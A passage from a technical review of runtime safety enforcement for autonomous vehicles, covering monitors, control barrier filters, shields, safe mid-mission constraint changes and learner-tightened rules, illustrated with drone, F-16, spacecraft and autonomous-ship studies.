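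Engineers usually verify the fallback controller, but some designs use an unverified one. These designs store the last path the monitor accepted and follow it if the fallback fails to find a new one. Fallbacks can also conflict. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and cross a no-fly boundary, a design that handles the most urgent danger first may avoid the ground but cross the boundary.

NASA's ICAROUS software protects drones with monitors and a decision component. Balachandran, Muñoz and colleagues describe its second version in *Independent Configurable Architecture for Reliable Operation of Unmanned Systems*. The monitors check for approaching boundaries, nearby aircraft and departures from the flight plan. When a monitor detects a conflict, the decision component overrides the mission software and calls other software to compute a way to resolve it. The mission resumes once all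 conflicts are over.

The ICAROUS team used a theorem prover to verify most of the core algorithms, including the test of whether a point lies inside a boundary and the method for keeping clear of traffic. These proofs do not guarantee that every response is safe overall. A monitor can propose a simple manoeuvre guaranteed to avoid one conflict, but the manoeuvre may leave another unresolved, and the monitor does not predict conflicts that could follow.

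In one flight test at NASA's Langley Research Center, the team planned a route through road intersections that they had marked as no-fly zones. ICAROUS detected the conflicts and steered the drone around the intersections. In the traffic tests, it had to keep other vehicles outside a cylinder 12 metres in radius and 100 metres high. In one encounter that Balachandran and colleagues report in detail, the drone changed direction twice to avoid a stationary vehicle on the ground.

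The traffic tests were easier than a real encounter might be. The vehicles broadcast their positions by radio, so the drone did not have to detect aircraft that weren't broadcasting. For safety, the team also kept the other vehicles at different altitudes. The tested version had no monitor for battery health, and any new type of constraint needs its own monitor and a way to resolve conflicts. So operators could move a no-fly zone between missions, but adding a battery rule would require new software.

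### Changing a command as little as possible

Switching between two controllers can be abrupt, and repeated switching can wear out the equipment that carries out their commands. A filter instead makes the smallest change that keeps the system safe.

Many filters use a control barrier function, h, which measures how far the system is from the edge of its safe set. It is positive inside the set, zero at the edge and negative outside. The filter permits a command only if:

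dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which the margin h changes. The function α increases with h and is zero when h is zero. The margin may therefore shrink quickly when it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all at the edge of the set, where it is zero. If the system starts inside the set and always obeys this inequality, it stays inside.

Hobbs and colleagues apply this to an object moving towards a wall, with an acceleration u between −1 (full braking) and 1 (full acceleration). At distance d and speed v, the barrier function is h = 2d − v². With α(h) = h, the inequality becomes:

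−2v(1 + u) + 2d − v² ≥ 0

At a speed of 1, an object 2 units from the wall may accelerate at up to 0.5. At 1 unit it must brake at half strength or more, and at 0.5 units it must brake fully. The filter selects the permitted acceleration u closest to the controller's proposed value by minimising (u − u_proposed)². If the controller outputs full acceleration at 2 units, the filter reduces it to 0.5, but it leaves an output of 0.3 unchanged.

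The function h = 2d − v² works because it includes the braking distance. Using only the distance to the wall, d, would give the filter no way to choose a command, because d changes at a rate of −v, which does not depend on the current acceleration. Finding a suitable function is the hard part for a complicated vehicle, because the function must account for the limits of the engines and brakes.

Recent spacecraft studies use these filters for work close to other satellites. Meinert, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations*, turned European Space Agency guidelines into constraints for capturing a tumbling satellite. Separate filters control the spacecraft's position, its orientation and its robotic arm. Each filter accounts for the safe commands already chosen for the other parts that affect it. The team tested the design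 in simulation at various tumbling rates.

Meinert, Baldauf and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Guaranteed Imitation Learning from Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, put a filter after a neural network trained to copy a slower controller. They also used the barrier conditions during training so that the filter would intervene less often. In numerical experiments, the filtered network satisfied the safety constraints and performed about as well as the controller it copied. It ran fast enough for real-time use on a commercial processor.

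A version of this method has flown on a modified F-16. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, mixed the pilot's command with one from a fallback manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn:

u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_fallback

The value of λ is close to 0 well inside the safe set and rises to 1 at its edge. This avoids some calculations that become slow for a detailed aircraft model. In September 2024, the team tested 14 scenarios over five flights, in which the pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. In one test, the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then descend below 18,700 feet, and the system kept the aircraft between those altitudes.

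There is less flight evidence for spacecraft. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, describe a neural network that controlled where a small satellite pointed in orbit. The network kept a sensor at least 45 degrees from the Sun, although it had to turn the satellite away from its target to do so. They recommend an enforcement layer for such controllers, but leave the results of their own layer to future work. They note that a layer that can access only a controller's waypoints cannot directly enforce limits on torque or speed.

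### Removing unsafe choices with a shield

A shield does a similar job for systems with a finite number of states, and software can compute it from a list of safety properties. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduces the method with the example of traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never both have a green light, and both lights must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches. Both lights must also be red between a green light on one road and a green light on the other. To enforce this last rule, the shield has to store which road had the green light before.

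The software treats the problem as a game. At each step, the environment chooses an input, such as the arrival of an emergency vehicle, and the system then chooses the lights. The software finds every state from which the system can obey the rules forever, whatever the environment does. These states are like the safe set in the car example, and the shield permits only choices that keep the system in them.

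Suppose the farm road has a green light and the controller outputs green for both roads. The shield can keep only the farm road green, or turn both lights red. It has to choose immediately, before later inputs arrive. It then monitors the controller as though either output might have been the intended one, until a later output rules one of them out. This helps the shield avoid unnecessary changes later.

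The shield of Bloem and colleagues acts after the controller chooses an action, but a shield can also act before. *TEMPEST* (Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that produces both types. A shield that acts before the decision gives the controller a list of permitted actions, so the controller must be able to choose from a list. A shield that acts after the decision replaces any unsafe action and can be used with a controller that was not designed to work with a shield.

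TEMPEST can also handle chance. For each action, it calculates the highest probability of staying safe over a set number of steps, such as 14. An absolute threshold of 0.9 blocks every action below that probability. A relative threshold of 0.95 blocks every action whose probability is below 95% of the best one available. If the best action in a state has a probability of only 0.8, the absolute threshold blocks every action, while the relative threshold still permits the best one. Both thresholds cover only a fixed number of steps, and Heck and colleagues showed that risks that are acceptable at each step can add up to too much over a whole run.

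### Where the guarantee stops

An enforcement layer acts on the state that the sensors report, which may be out of date. If a car is moving at 20 metres per second and its position reading is half a second old, the car is 10 metres closer to the wall than the reading indicates. The layer therefore has to start braking when the reading shows 35 metres to the wall instead of 25. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics*, note that limits on power and cooling can slow a spacecraft's computers, so that it acts on older observations. Issuing commands more often does not necessarily make those observations newer.

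A wrong reading can make the layer itself dangerous. With a faulty navigation system, Auto GCAS might roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. To prevent this, Auto GCAS monitors the systems it depends on and does not start a recovery if one of them has failed, which leaves the pilot without protection. The 2022 tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues recommends checks for missing signals and for values outside a reasonable range, although a wrong but plausible reading could pass both.

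The layer also needs time to calculate, and the vehicle needs time to respond. A simulation of the fallback path usually checks it only at intervals, so it could miss a brief violation between checks. Checking more often reduces this risk but takes more computing power. The barrier inequality guarantees safety if the command can change continuously, but a real computer updates the command at intervals. Engineers can add a margin to allow for the time between updates, but the layer then intervenes earlier.

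Even with perfect sensors, the guarantee depends on how well the model describes the vehicle. Engineers can allow for model errors by proving the constraint for every disturbance up to a stated size. In the wall example, suppose wind can push the object towards the wall with an acceleration of up to 0.2. The object's guaranteed deceleration then falls from 1 to 0.8, so its stopping distance from a speed of 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.625. A stronger wind would violate the environment assumption.

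The F-16 tests showed a small mismatch of this kind. The model represented the aircraft as a point, ignored wind and assumed that the g-force would approach its commanded value without overshooting it. In the model, keeping the command between 0.2 and 4 g therefore kept the aircraft within the same limits. In flight, the filter's commands stayed within those limits, but Singletary and colleagues measured overshoots of a fraction of a g, which they attribute to the delay between a command and the aircraft's response.

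A theorem about an algorithm applies to the flight code only if the code implements that algorithm correctly, which is why Mussot and colleagues put so much effort into the steps between their model and the final C program. A barrier-function filter also relies on a numerical solver to find a permitted command before the next control step. If several constraints conflict, or the vehicle has already left the safe set, no permitted command may exist, so the system needs a fallback controller for that case too.

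## How can constraints be changed in mid-mission?

A new constraint can put a vehicle outside its safe set even if the vehicle has not moved. For example, if operators draw a no-fly zone around a drone, the drone is immediately in violation, even if it has obeyed every rule so far. Engineers therefore need to treat the change itself as a hazard, whether ground staff or on-board software makes it.

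Suppose the spacecraft is in (Prepare, On) and the Operate rule, which forbids Operate while the payload is Off, is in force. The ground then bans (Prepare, On), perhaps because the payload is overheating in that mode. Either of two commands would end the violation. "Payload off" leads to (Prepare, Off) and "operate" leads to (Operate, On), and both states satisfy both rules.

Switching the payload off leaves the spacecraft unable to accept another command, because in (Prepare, Off) the Operate rule blocks "operate" and the new ban blocks "payload on". The spacecraft breaks no rule while it waits there.

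### When a switch is safe

A check that looks only at the present state and the next one would miss this trap, as it did for the car near the wall. Engineers need the safe set for the new constraints, and every state in it must also have a permitted move. Software can find this set by starting with every state that satisfies the constraints and repeatedly deleting those with no way to stay inside:

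W₀ = G

Wₖ₊₁ = {x ∈ Wₖ : for some command, every possible outcome from x lies in Wₖ}

G is the set of states that satisfy the new constraints. When a pass deletes no states, the software has reached a fixed point, and the remaining states form the safe set W. In a finite model the software must eventually reach one, because every earlier pass deletes at least one state.

For the spacecraft, G contains four states:

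| State | Moves that stay in G | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle, Off | To (Idle, On) or (Prepare, Off) | Keep | Keep |
| Idle, On | To (Idle, Off) | Keep | Keep |
| Prepare, Off | None | Delete | – |
| Operate, On | To (Idle, On) | Keep | Keep |

A switch is safe if the current state is in W, or if a verified transition leads from it into W. The spacecraft's state, (Prepare, On), is outside W, but "operate" takes it to (Operate, On), which is in W. It can then return to Idle, but it cannot operate again while the ban lasts, because the only way into (Operate, On) is through the banned state. Being in W therefore guarantees that the spacecraft can obey the rules forever, but not that it can continue its mission.

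Uncontrollable events make W smaller. If a fault can switch the payload off, (Operate, On) is also removed from W, as it was in the supervisory-control example. The route through Operate is then risky for as long as the spacecraft stays in that mode, and somebody has to decide whether to accept the risk.

Macktoobian and Wonham (2022), in *Automatic Reconfiguration of Untimed Discrete-Event Systems*, put the same question in terms of supervisory control. They designate the states in which a system may change configuration. An algorithm works backwards from those states to determine whether the system is guaranteed to reach one of them in a finite number of steps after a user orders a change.

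Sometimes the system can keep its current constraints until it can change them safely. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, consider a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves. At each step, its shield treats everything beyond sensor range as unsafe, so it can keep the robot inside the area already seen. The robot keeps using this shield until the software finds a new one that can guarantee safety from the robot's current position. Corsi and colleagues prove that a safe command is always available under this scheme.

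The proof assumes that the obstacles do not move. An area that was clear when the robot saw it stays clear, so the old shield remains safe however long the robot waits. If the obstacles could move, or if a fault had made the old rules dangerous, waiting would not be guaranteed to be safe.

### Specifying the transition

Controller synthesis automatically computes a controller from a model and a list of requirements, which the controller satisfies by construction. When the mission changes partway through, the requirements must cover the old mission, the new one and the transition between them. *Dynamic update of discrete event controllers* (2020) introduced a method that guarantees that the transition is safe and eventually happens. *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs*, by researchers in Argentina and at Imperial College London, extends the method to drone missions with liveness properties,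 such as repeatedly patrolling two places.

The specification uses separate events for dropping the old mission's rules, adopting the new ones and changing the software modules. The new controller must meet four conditions:

- The old safety rules hold until the controller declares that it has dropped them.
- The new mission's requirements hold from the moment the controller declares that it has adopted them.
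- Once the new controller is installed, both declarations and the change of modules eventually happen.
- A transition requirement, which the user writes, holds throughout.

The standard transition requirement is □(¬OldStopped ∨ NewStarted), which means that the rules of at least one of the two missions must always be in force. To satisfy it, the drone has to reach a state acceptable to both missions, adopt the new rules and then drop the old ones.

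Such a state may not exist. In one example, a drone patrols the left column of a small grid while the right column is a no-fly zone. The user then moves the patrol to the right column and the no-fly zone to the left. Every cell is forbidden under one mission or the other, so the synthesis finds no solution. Removing the transition requirement would produce a controller, but it could do anything between dropping the old rules and adopting the new ones. The paper instead permits a gap but restricts the drone during it to the two bottom cells, where it crosses from one column to the other.

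The user also has to decide whether the old mission's unfinished obligations carry over to the new one. By default, the drone method drops the old liveness obligations, because a requirement to complete every pending delivery would make it impossible to abort one. *Live Synthesis* (Finkbeiner, Klein and Metzger, 2021) instead keeps unfinished obligations. Its example is a satellite that relays data from several base stations on Mars. Each station sends a measurement and waits for an instruction, and the satellite reports to Earth only while all stations keep sending data.

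If one station fails, the reports stop, so the satellite needs a new controller that leaves the broken station out. But another station may still be waiting for an instruction that the old controller was required to send. In the method of Finkbeiner and colleagues, the new controller has to meet any obligations still open at the time of the update, but the old specification can't create new ones after that.

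*Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related case, in which a new goal is added to the old one. The software evaluates the old goal over the whole mission, including what has already happened, and the new goal only from the moment it is added. It records progress on the old goal and continues from there. It can also detect when the two goals conflict, but the paper leaves the choice of which goal to drop to future work.

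For now, whoever writes the specification makes that choice. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes adapting to changes without losing provable guarantees as a central open challenge. It notes that once a change has happened, there may be no response left to compute.

### What the drone flights showed

*Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs* reports tests of four mission changes. A laptop on the ground computed each new controller and uploaded it during the flight.

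| Change of mission | Aircraft | Locations in the original mission | Time to compute the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patrol areas and a different no-fly zone | Real quadcopter | 163 | 7.4 s |
| High patrol becomes a low search for red objects | Real quadcopter | 48 | 15 s |
| Survey area halved because the battery drains too fast | Simulated fixed-wing aircraft | 1,251 | 1.8 s |
| Fire lookout becomes a closer survey | Simulated quadcopter | 1,834 | 36.8 s |

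The missions with the most locations were not always the slowest to update. In the two simulated cases, the model steps through the locations with an iterator instead of representing each one separately, so its size depends much less on the map. The times cover only the computation, not the time a person spent writing the new mission and the transition requirement.

In the first flight, the drone was inside the new no-fly zone when it dropped the old rules, and it adopted the new rules only after leaving the zone. During the gap, neither mission's main no-fly zone applied, and the transition requirement only kept the drone away from two local obstacles. The controller followed the specification exactly, and the drone's safety during the gap depended on the user having listed the right obstacles.

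The fire-monitoring simulation shows how literally a synthesised controller follows its requirements. The new controller took over while the aircraft was flying between two locations. It waited until the aircraft arrived, reset the iterator so that the survey would cover the whole area, and then switched to the new mission. Before loading the new camera module, it made the aircraft turn a full circle on the spot, which served no purpose but was allowed by the requirements.

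These tests show that the method works on several typical missions. All the tests involve a single aircraft, and the team checked informally that its behaviour matched the intended mission. The paper also warns that the results may not apply to other vehicles.

### What to do while synthesis is running

A vehicle keeps moving while software computes its new controller, so nobody can be sure what state it will be in when the computation finishes. The drone team therefore computes one controller that can take over from any state the old one might reach, along with a function that matches each state of the old controller to a starting state of the new one.

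In their delivery example, synthesis of a new controller begins while a drone is carrying two packages towards a drop-off point. The same new controller handles both possible timings. If synthesis finishes before the drone arrives, the controller takes over with both packages still on board and has to deliver them under the new rules. If it finishes after the drone has arrived, those packages are already gone and the drone is carrying a different one.

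Finkbeiner and colleagues distinguish an update that is correct after one known history from an update that is correct at any moment. The first kind can use exact information about what the system has done, but that information may be out of date by the time the new controller is ready. The second kind stays valid while the controller is being computed, but it has to cover every obligation the system might still have to meet. In the worst case, the computing time for either kind grows doubly exponentially with the size of the specifications. The drone team restricts its specifications to a class for which synthesis takes polynomial time.

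The old controller can run until the new one is ready if the old constraints are still safe. If the change is a response to danger, the vehicle needs somewhere safe to wait. An aircraft flying at 20 metres per second would travel about 740 metres during the longest computation above, which took 36.8 seconds. Engineers can prepare a holding manoeuvre, such as circling, and have the aircraft begin it before synthesis starts. The whole manoeuvre has to satisfy both the old and new constraints, but checking it is easier than checking a complete mission.

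### Preparing for changes in advance

Software can also do much of the computation before launch. With 20 rules, there are more than a million combinations, too many to prepare a shield for each. Corsi and colleagues instead compute one shield per rule. When a set of rules becomes active, the on-board software keeps only the commands that all the shields for those rules permit, then removes any deadlocks with the deletion procedure described above. Corsi and colleagues prove that this loses no safe option, provided the individual shields were as permissive as possible.

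In robot experiments, preparation took minutes and each adaptation took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds. Computing a new shield from scratch was up to five times slower. The method covers only safety properties, and every rule must be listed in advance.

Permissive strategy templates extend the idea to liveness. Ordinary synthesis returns one strategy, which may stop working if a single move becomes unavailable, even though other strategies would still work. A template stores conditions that many correct strategies share. Anand and colleagues (2023) compute these conditions by treating the controller and its environment as players in a turn-based game.

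Some moves are unsafe, so the controller must never make them. Others are co-live, which means that it may make them only finitely many times. The template also contains live groups, the sets of moves introduced earlier that keep the system returning to its goals. One example has six states, a to f, and three requirements:

- The system must never reach f. This makes the move d→e unsafe, because the controller cannot guarantee avoiding f from e.
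- It must keep visiting c or d. This creates a live group of a→c and a→d.
- It must eventually stop visiting b. This makes a→b, d→b and d→e co-live.

A controller that alternates between a→c and a→d, and always returns from d to a, meets all three sets of conditions. When a move fails, the software marks it as unsafe and checks the template again. To add a requirement, it computes a template for that requirement alone and combines it with the old template.

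The combination has a conflict if every move from some state is unsafe or co-live, or if a live group requires progress from a state where all the group's moves are unsafe or co-live. Checking for conflicts and extracting a controller takes time proportional to the number of moves. If there is a conflict, the software must repeat the synthesis. For conflicting requirements, it also adds the condition that the system eventually stops visiting the states where the conflict arose.

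Even then, the method can miss a solution. Suppose one requirement is that the system eventually stops visiting b, and another can be met either by visiting b again and again or by staying at a for ever. Staying at a satisfies both, but the template for the second requirement stores only strategies that head for b, so the combined method finds no strategy. A failure to combine templates therefore doesn't prove that the new constraints are impossible to meet. If the only change is that some moves are lost, repeating the synthesis always finds a strategy if one exists.

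On more than 1,400 benchmark games in which requirements arrived one at a time, the template tool took 91 milliseconds on average, against 208 for an established solver, and was faster in 97% of cases. When all the requirements were known from the start, it was slightly slower on average, at 60 milliseconds against 47, so the benefit comes mainly from reuse. In a separate test on over 200 games, most had no conflict even when 30% of the controller's moves failed. Those failures were random, but a real fault might remove related moves together, such as every move that needs the same thruster, and so leave fewer alternatives.

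Templates can also guide a learned policy. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) uses them in a shield that changes the policy's action probabilities. An adjustable setting determines how strongly the shield pushes the system towards its liveness goals. For example, a robot could follow its learned policy closely most of the time, then go straight to a charger when its battery runs low. In the paper's demonstration, users can add walls and goals while the robot is moving, and the software recomputes the shield.

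### When both sides move at once

The 2023 method assumes that the system and its environment take turns. In practice, wind can push a drone while it is moving, and two robots may choose directions at the same moment. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier and colleagues, 2026) extends templates to these concurrent games.

In one example, a robot has to enter a green area alone while another robot moves around the same grid. Each can go clockwise or anticlockwise. If the first robot always picks the same direction in a given state, the second can choose a move that stops it from succeeding. If the first robot instead picks at random, with some chance of each direction, it eventually succeeds with probability 1.

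A concurrent template therefore sets conditions on probabilities. For an action needed for progress, the probabilities of taking it must add up to infinity over all visits. Probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition, but 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to only 1, so the robot might stop trying before it succeeds. For a co-live action, the sum must be finite.

The robot can adapt within these limits. In 10,000 simulated runs for each setting, a robot that observed the other's habits and adjusted its probabilities often reached the green area in noticeably fewer steps than one that always gave its options equal probability. The template guaranteed eventual success in both cases.

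Adding requirements caused more trouble. In tests on four games, adding one requirement to visit certain states again and again caused a conflict in up to 36% of samples. Conflicts were more common when there were more requirements, and when the system was required to eventually stay within certain states. The tool was also noticeably slower than the turn-based one. A vehicle that relies on such templates still needs time, computing power and a safe place to wait in case synthesis has to start again.

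### Swapping the rules and going back

Once a new set of constraints is ready, the software should install the whole set in one step (an atomic update). Suppose the spacecraft is in (Operate, On) and the ground wants to replace the Idle rule, which requires the payload to be Off during Idle, with the Operate rule. Each rule alone leaves a way out of that state. If the software adds the new rule before it removes the old one, the two together briefly block every command. If it removes the old rule first, a "payload off" command could arrive before the new one is in place and put the spacecraft in a state that the new rule forbids.

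The software's check that a switch is safe also applies only to the state it checked, so no command should take effect between the check and the swap. In a single step, the update manager in *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs* reads the old controller's state, installs the new controller and sets its matching state. The paper also treats the change of software modules as a single step, which it describes as a simplification.

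Until the swap, cancelling an update is easy because the old controller is still running. After the swap, returning to the old constraints is another mid-mission change and needs the same check. In the patrol example, a drone that has moved to its new area is inside the old no-fly zone, so restoring the old rules would immediately put it in violation. Restoring them also would not recover the charge the drone has used. Operators who want to be able to go back need a verified route into the old safe set as well as a copy of the old rules.

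The drone architecture has no full rollback. Its nearest equivalent is a preset fallback controller, which takes over when the current controller has no action for an event. An update can make this fallback unsafe too, for instance if its route home crosses a new no-fly zone. So engineers have to check the fallback against the new constraints before the swap, and replace it in the same step if it fails the check.

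## Is it safe to let on-board learning tighten the constraints?

Ground staff can check each new set of constraints if they send only a few per mission. A learning component might propose several a day, with nobody free to review them. One answer is to let the component tighten the constraints but allow only people to loosen them.

The argument for this rule is that removing runs cannot break a safety property that engineers have proved for all of them. The property still holds even if the learner misreads its data or reacts to a fault that never happened. Engineers therefore don't have to prove anything about the learner itself, though they would if it could permit new behaviour. On this view, the worst a mistaken constraint can do is waste mission time.

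That is true only if the vehicle can safely do less. Many vehicles can't, at least not in every situation.

### What a tighter rule can cost

The mildest harm from tightening the constraints is that the system can no longer do its job. If a rover's learner bans slopes above 15 degrees after one slip, the rover may be unable to reach the rock it was sent to study. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), an analysis of robots that handle objects, treats it as a design requirement that a safety intervention must not make the task permanently impossible.

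Deadlock is worse, and a learner can cause it by adding a rule that is harmless by itself. If the spacecraft's Operate rule is already in force and the learner adds the Idle rule, the spacecraft gets stuck as soon as it starts operating.

In some systems, doing nothing is dangerous. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. The pump must run at the next step if the water is high, but it must be off at the next step if methane is present, because running it could cause an explosion. The designers assume that high water and methane never occur together.

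Suppose a faulty methane sensor leads a learner to ban the pump altogether. When the water rises, the controller has no permitted action that satisfies the water rule. Every run of the model ends at that point, so no run contains a violation, even though the water in the mine keeps rising. The ban has removed the controller's response to an uncontrollable event, but the event can still happen, so the narrowed model no longer describes the mine.

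Aircraft have a similar problem. A fixed-wing drone can wait by flying in circles, but if its learner bans left turns after one fault and right turns after another, the drone can no longer wait.

### Which changes to a plan need no new proof

Gordon (2000), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, worked out which changes a learner can make without re-verification. Her running example has three agents on another planet: a rover that collects samples, a second rover that carries them, and a lander that receives them and transmits data to Earth.

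Each agent's plan is a finite-state machine whose states are subtasks such as "receiving" or "transmitting". Each transition has a condition listing the combinations of agents' actions that trigger it. Engineers verify the plans before deployment. After deployment, an evolutionary algorithm alters the plans one small change at a time.

Gordon considers two classes of property. An invariance property, □¬p, says that p never happens, for example that the carrier rover never delivers while the lander is transmitting. A response property, □(p → ◇q), says that q eventually follows every p, for example that the lander eventually receives something whenever the collecting rover has made a delivery. Invariance is a kind of safety property and response is a kind of liveness property. For a single plan, the results are:

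| Change to the plan | Invariance properties | Response properties |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a transition, or remove actions from its condition | Preserved | Preserved |
| Move actions to another existing transition out of the same state | Preserved | Can fail |
| Move actions to a loop back to the same state ("stay") | Preserved | Can fail |
| Move actions to a new transition into a different state | Can fail | Can fail |
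| Add a transition, or add actions to its condition | Can fail | Can fail |

Only deletion and removal are pure tightening, and the inclusion argument proves that they preserve invariance properties. Moving actions along existing transitions, or into a loop, also preserves invariance properties, because these depend only on which actions can occur and neither change makes a new action or state reachable. Response properties also depend on the order of actions.

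Gordon suggests the "stay" change for a rover that is stuck at the lander. The learner deletes a transition to another state and adds a loop back to the current one. This can violate the property □(a → ◇d), which requires d to eventually follow every a, even though it looks harmless for an agent that cannot move on to stay where it is. In Gordon's counterexample, action a originally leads from state 2 to state 3, and d always follows eventually. Once a loops back to state 2, the plan allows b followed by endless repetitions of a, without d ever occurring.

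When several agents each have their own plan, only deletion and removal keep their guarantees. Suppose the lander normally switches from transmitting to receiving while the carrier rover is picking up samples, but a "stay" change keeps the lander transmitting. The rover then enters its delivering state, where it can only deliver, so it can deliver while the lander is transmitting. The invariance property forbids this.

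Even deleting actions needs care. If the lander's transmitter breaks, its learner can delete the "transmit" action without re-verification, and both example properties still hold. But neither property requires the lander to send data to Earth, and it can no longer do so. Gordon's results also apply only to infinite runs. A plan with no infinite runs satisfies every property, so the learner has to check separately that at least one remains. A plan that passes this check could still reach a deadlock, so engineers need the deadlock search as well.

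### What the half-billion-fold speed-up measured

Gordon gives algorithms that recheck only part of the plan after a change that can break a property. One starts at the changed state, if the original verification reached it, and at first follows only the changed action. With three agents of 45 states each, it cut the average checking time from 0.40 seconds to under 0.002 seconds for invariance properties, and from 0.77 seconds to 0.09 seconds for response properties. These times include recombining the agents' plans.

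A much faster test applies when the learner adds actions to an existing transition. For a response property, the test rejects any new action that would require a response. If the old actions were all responses, the new ones must be too. The test doesn't search the plan, so its running time does not grow with the plan's size. It never accepts a harmful change, but it rejects some harmless ones.

The reported half-billion-fold speed-up comes from this test, which took about 6 microseconds on a late-1990s workstation, while full verification from scratch took 2,871 seconds (48 minutes). The plans were random and together formed a table of about 1.1 million entries.

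The baseline was slow mainly because the plans contained so many errors. The added actions led to an average of about 12,550 violations per run, and the full check looked for all of them, although a learner needs only one to reject a change. In the experiments on general changes, where no violations occurred, the full check took 0.77 seconds on plans of the same size, which is still about 130,000 times as long as 6 microseconds.

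Half of the fast test's verdicts on the 45-state plans were false alarms. Gordon argues that an agent can tolerate them, since it could try a long series of other changes in the time one full check takes. But all of this concerns a learner that loosens the constraints by adding permitted actions. The speed-up doesn't support the tightening-only rule, because deleting permitted actions requires no recheck of these properties.

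### A ship that blocks dangerous situations

Gordon's method does not handle probabilities or deadlines. *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent method, SAVE, which uses probabilities to determine what an autonomous ship should avoid. SAVE is designed for conditions outside the ODD, such as another vessel moving faster than expected.

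SAVE divides the ship's surroundings into situations. In one example, a situation combines the density of two types of vessel (none, low or high for each) with the shortest time to a possible collision (short or long), which gives 18 combinations. Before deployment, engineers use test data to estimate the probability of moving from each situation to every other, or into a failure. These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which chance alone determines the next state. At sea, the software repeats four steps:

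1. It updates the probabilities from what the ship has observed.
2. Starting from the current situation, a model checker calculates the probability of each failure within the next 50 situations. If every result is within its bound, the ship carries on.
3. Otherwise, the software gives each situation a criticality score, which is the amount by which it misses a requirement. If the required chance of success is 0.96 and a situation achieves only 0.85, its score is 0.11.
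4. It blocks the situation with the worst score and recalculates, until no violation remains or it reaches a limit on the number of blocked situations.

Vázquez and colleagues tested this on a simplified model of a ship among two types of crewed vessel, with a limit of four blocked situations. They created 20 variants by adding random disturbances to the probabilities. Without adaptation, every variant violated at least one requirement. SAVE removed the violations in 14 of them.

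The requirements were very weak. One says that the probability of having too little time to react must be below 0.99 within the next 50 situations. The other says that the probability of a near-catastrophic collision, with almost no distance left between the vessels, must be below 0.95 over the same period. If the risk were the same in every situation and independent of the past, a ship could run a 5.8% risk of such a collision in each one and still only just reach the limit:

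1 − (1 − 0.058)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

A probability cannot exceed 1, so the worst possible score against the collision bound is 0.05. In the variants that Vázquez and colleagues list as breaking that bound, the worst scores ranged from about 0.035 to just under 0.05. The modelled chance of a near-collision was therefore between 98% and almost 100% before SAVE acted, and any result below 95% counted as a success.

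A guarantee like this can be mathematically correct without giving any reason to let the ship sail. The experiment does show that the software can detect when a bound is violated and calculate a response. Engineers could set a much stricter bound, but the ship would probably have to block more situations to meet it. The 14 successes with a bound of 0.95 give little idea of how often the ship would meet the stricter one.

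The guarantee also depends on how accurate the estimated probabilities are. According to Heck and colleagues, shields that learn their safety model during operation can offer provable safety if the model's accuracy is formally guaranteed. The SAVE experiments altered the probabilities directly, so they did not test how accurately a ship could estimate them at sea.

### Can a ship refuse a situation?

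To block a situation, SAVE replaces every transition out of it with a single loop back to it, taken with probability 1. Once the modelled ship enters the situation, it never leaves, so it never reaches a failure from there. SAVE keeps the transitions into the situation, so the ship is as likely to enter it as before.

This step can account for the whole improvement in risk. Suppose half of all voyages reach a crowded situation, the other half never end in failure, and the software blocks the crowded situation. The calculated risk then falls to zero. But if a ship that tries to stop there has a near-collision one time in five, the true risk is 0.1.

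The loop resembles Gordon's "stay" change, but Gordon's states are subtasks in an agent's own plan, so a rover can decide to remain in its "delivering" state. SAVE's states describe the traffic, and the ship can't keep a short time to collision constant forever, because the movements of other vessels are uncontrollable events. Narrowing a probabilistic model also requires removing whole actions and leaving the chance outcomes unchanged. SAVE doesn't meet this condition, because a Markov chain has no separate actions to remove and each of its transitions combines the ship's behaviour with that of other vessels.

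Vázquez and colleagues interpret a blocked situation as a crash stop, an emergency manoeuvre to halt the ship, and leave its implementation to future work. Counting 14 successes therefore assumes that a crash stop always works and leaves the ship safe. A more realistic model would include the possible outcomes of the stop, including a collision while the ship is slowing down or lying still. Software could then compare stopping with turning away, or with choosing a quieter route before the traffic builds up.

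Stopping is often a poor choice at sea. A ship without propulsion drifts with the wind and current, and a stationary ship in a narrow channel obstructs other vessels. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, say that a vessel cannot always stop and wait for a human to take over. They cite experiments on highly automated inland vessels, where a takeover could be expected to take more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios, and a survey about merchant ships that suggests it would take minutes.

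Their own system fills that gap with a short manoeuvre. Software first works out several paths that stay on open water, then an AI model that interprets images picks one of them or holds the vessel's position. A remote operator can override it at any moment with a joystick. In scenes with a fire nearby, the chosen manoeuvres increased the distance from it. The learned component chooses among actions that other software has already checked, but that check uses a single camera image, so it cannot show where other vessels will be when the manoeuvre ends.

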